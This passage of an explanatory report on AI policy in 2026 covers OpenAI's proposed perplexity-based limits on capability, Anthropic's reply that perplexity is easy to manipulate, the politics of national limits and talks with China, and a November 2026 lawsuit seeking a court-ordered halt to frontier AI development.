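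On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which is a way of expressing how well a model predicts text:

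perplexity = e^L

Here L is the model's average loss per word, using natural logarithms. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that developers already know how to calculate. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied within days, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that it misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. Training by reward can add ability without improving prediction. A limit on perplexity would therefore encourage more of that training, and a model could become much more capable without crossing the limit. Kaplan nevertheless offered to work with OpenAI on the problem.

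OpenAI's proposal depends on other laboratories agreeing to limits that nobody has set, so it is not yet a voluntary promise. A federal law would remove the need for agreement among laboratories in the United States, but President Trump had opposed slowing down that summer. The argument about China is also an argument against any one country acting alone, since people who fear losing the race will see a national limit as helping the other side. The talks with Xi therefore matter more to the pacing proposals than their vague results suggest.

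### The lawsuit for a halt

Some campaigners have gone to court rather than wait for companies or Congress to act. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other non-profit groups filed a lawsuit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

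In 2023, sceptics suspected such warnings were a kind of advertising. The plaintiffs are now using them as evidence that the companies knew about the danger and carried on. The companies can answer that a warning about what AI might do in future doesn't prove that selling it today is unfair, and the court would have to decide whether a law about business conduct covers such risks. A ruling for the plaintiffs could create an enforceable duty to stop building more powerful models, which the three states' rules on publishing, reporting and audits do not impose.
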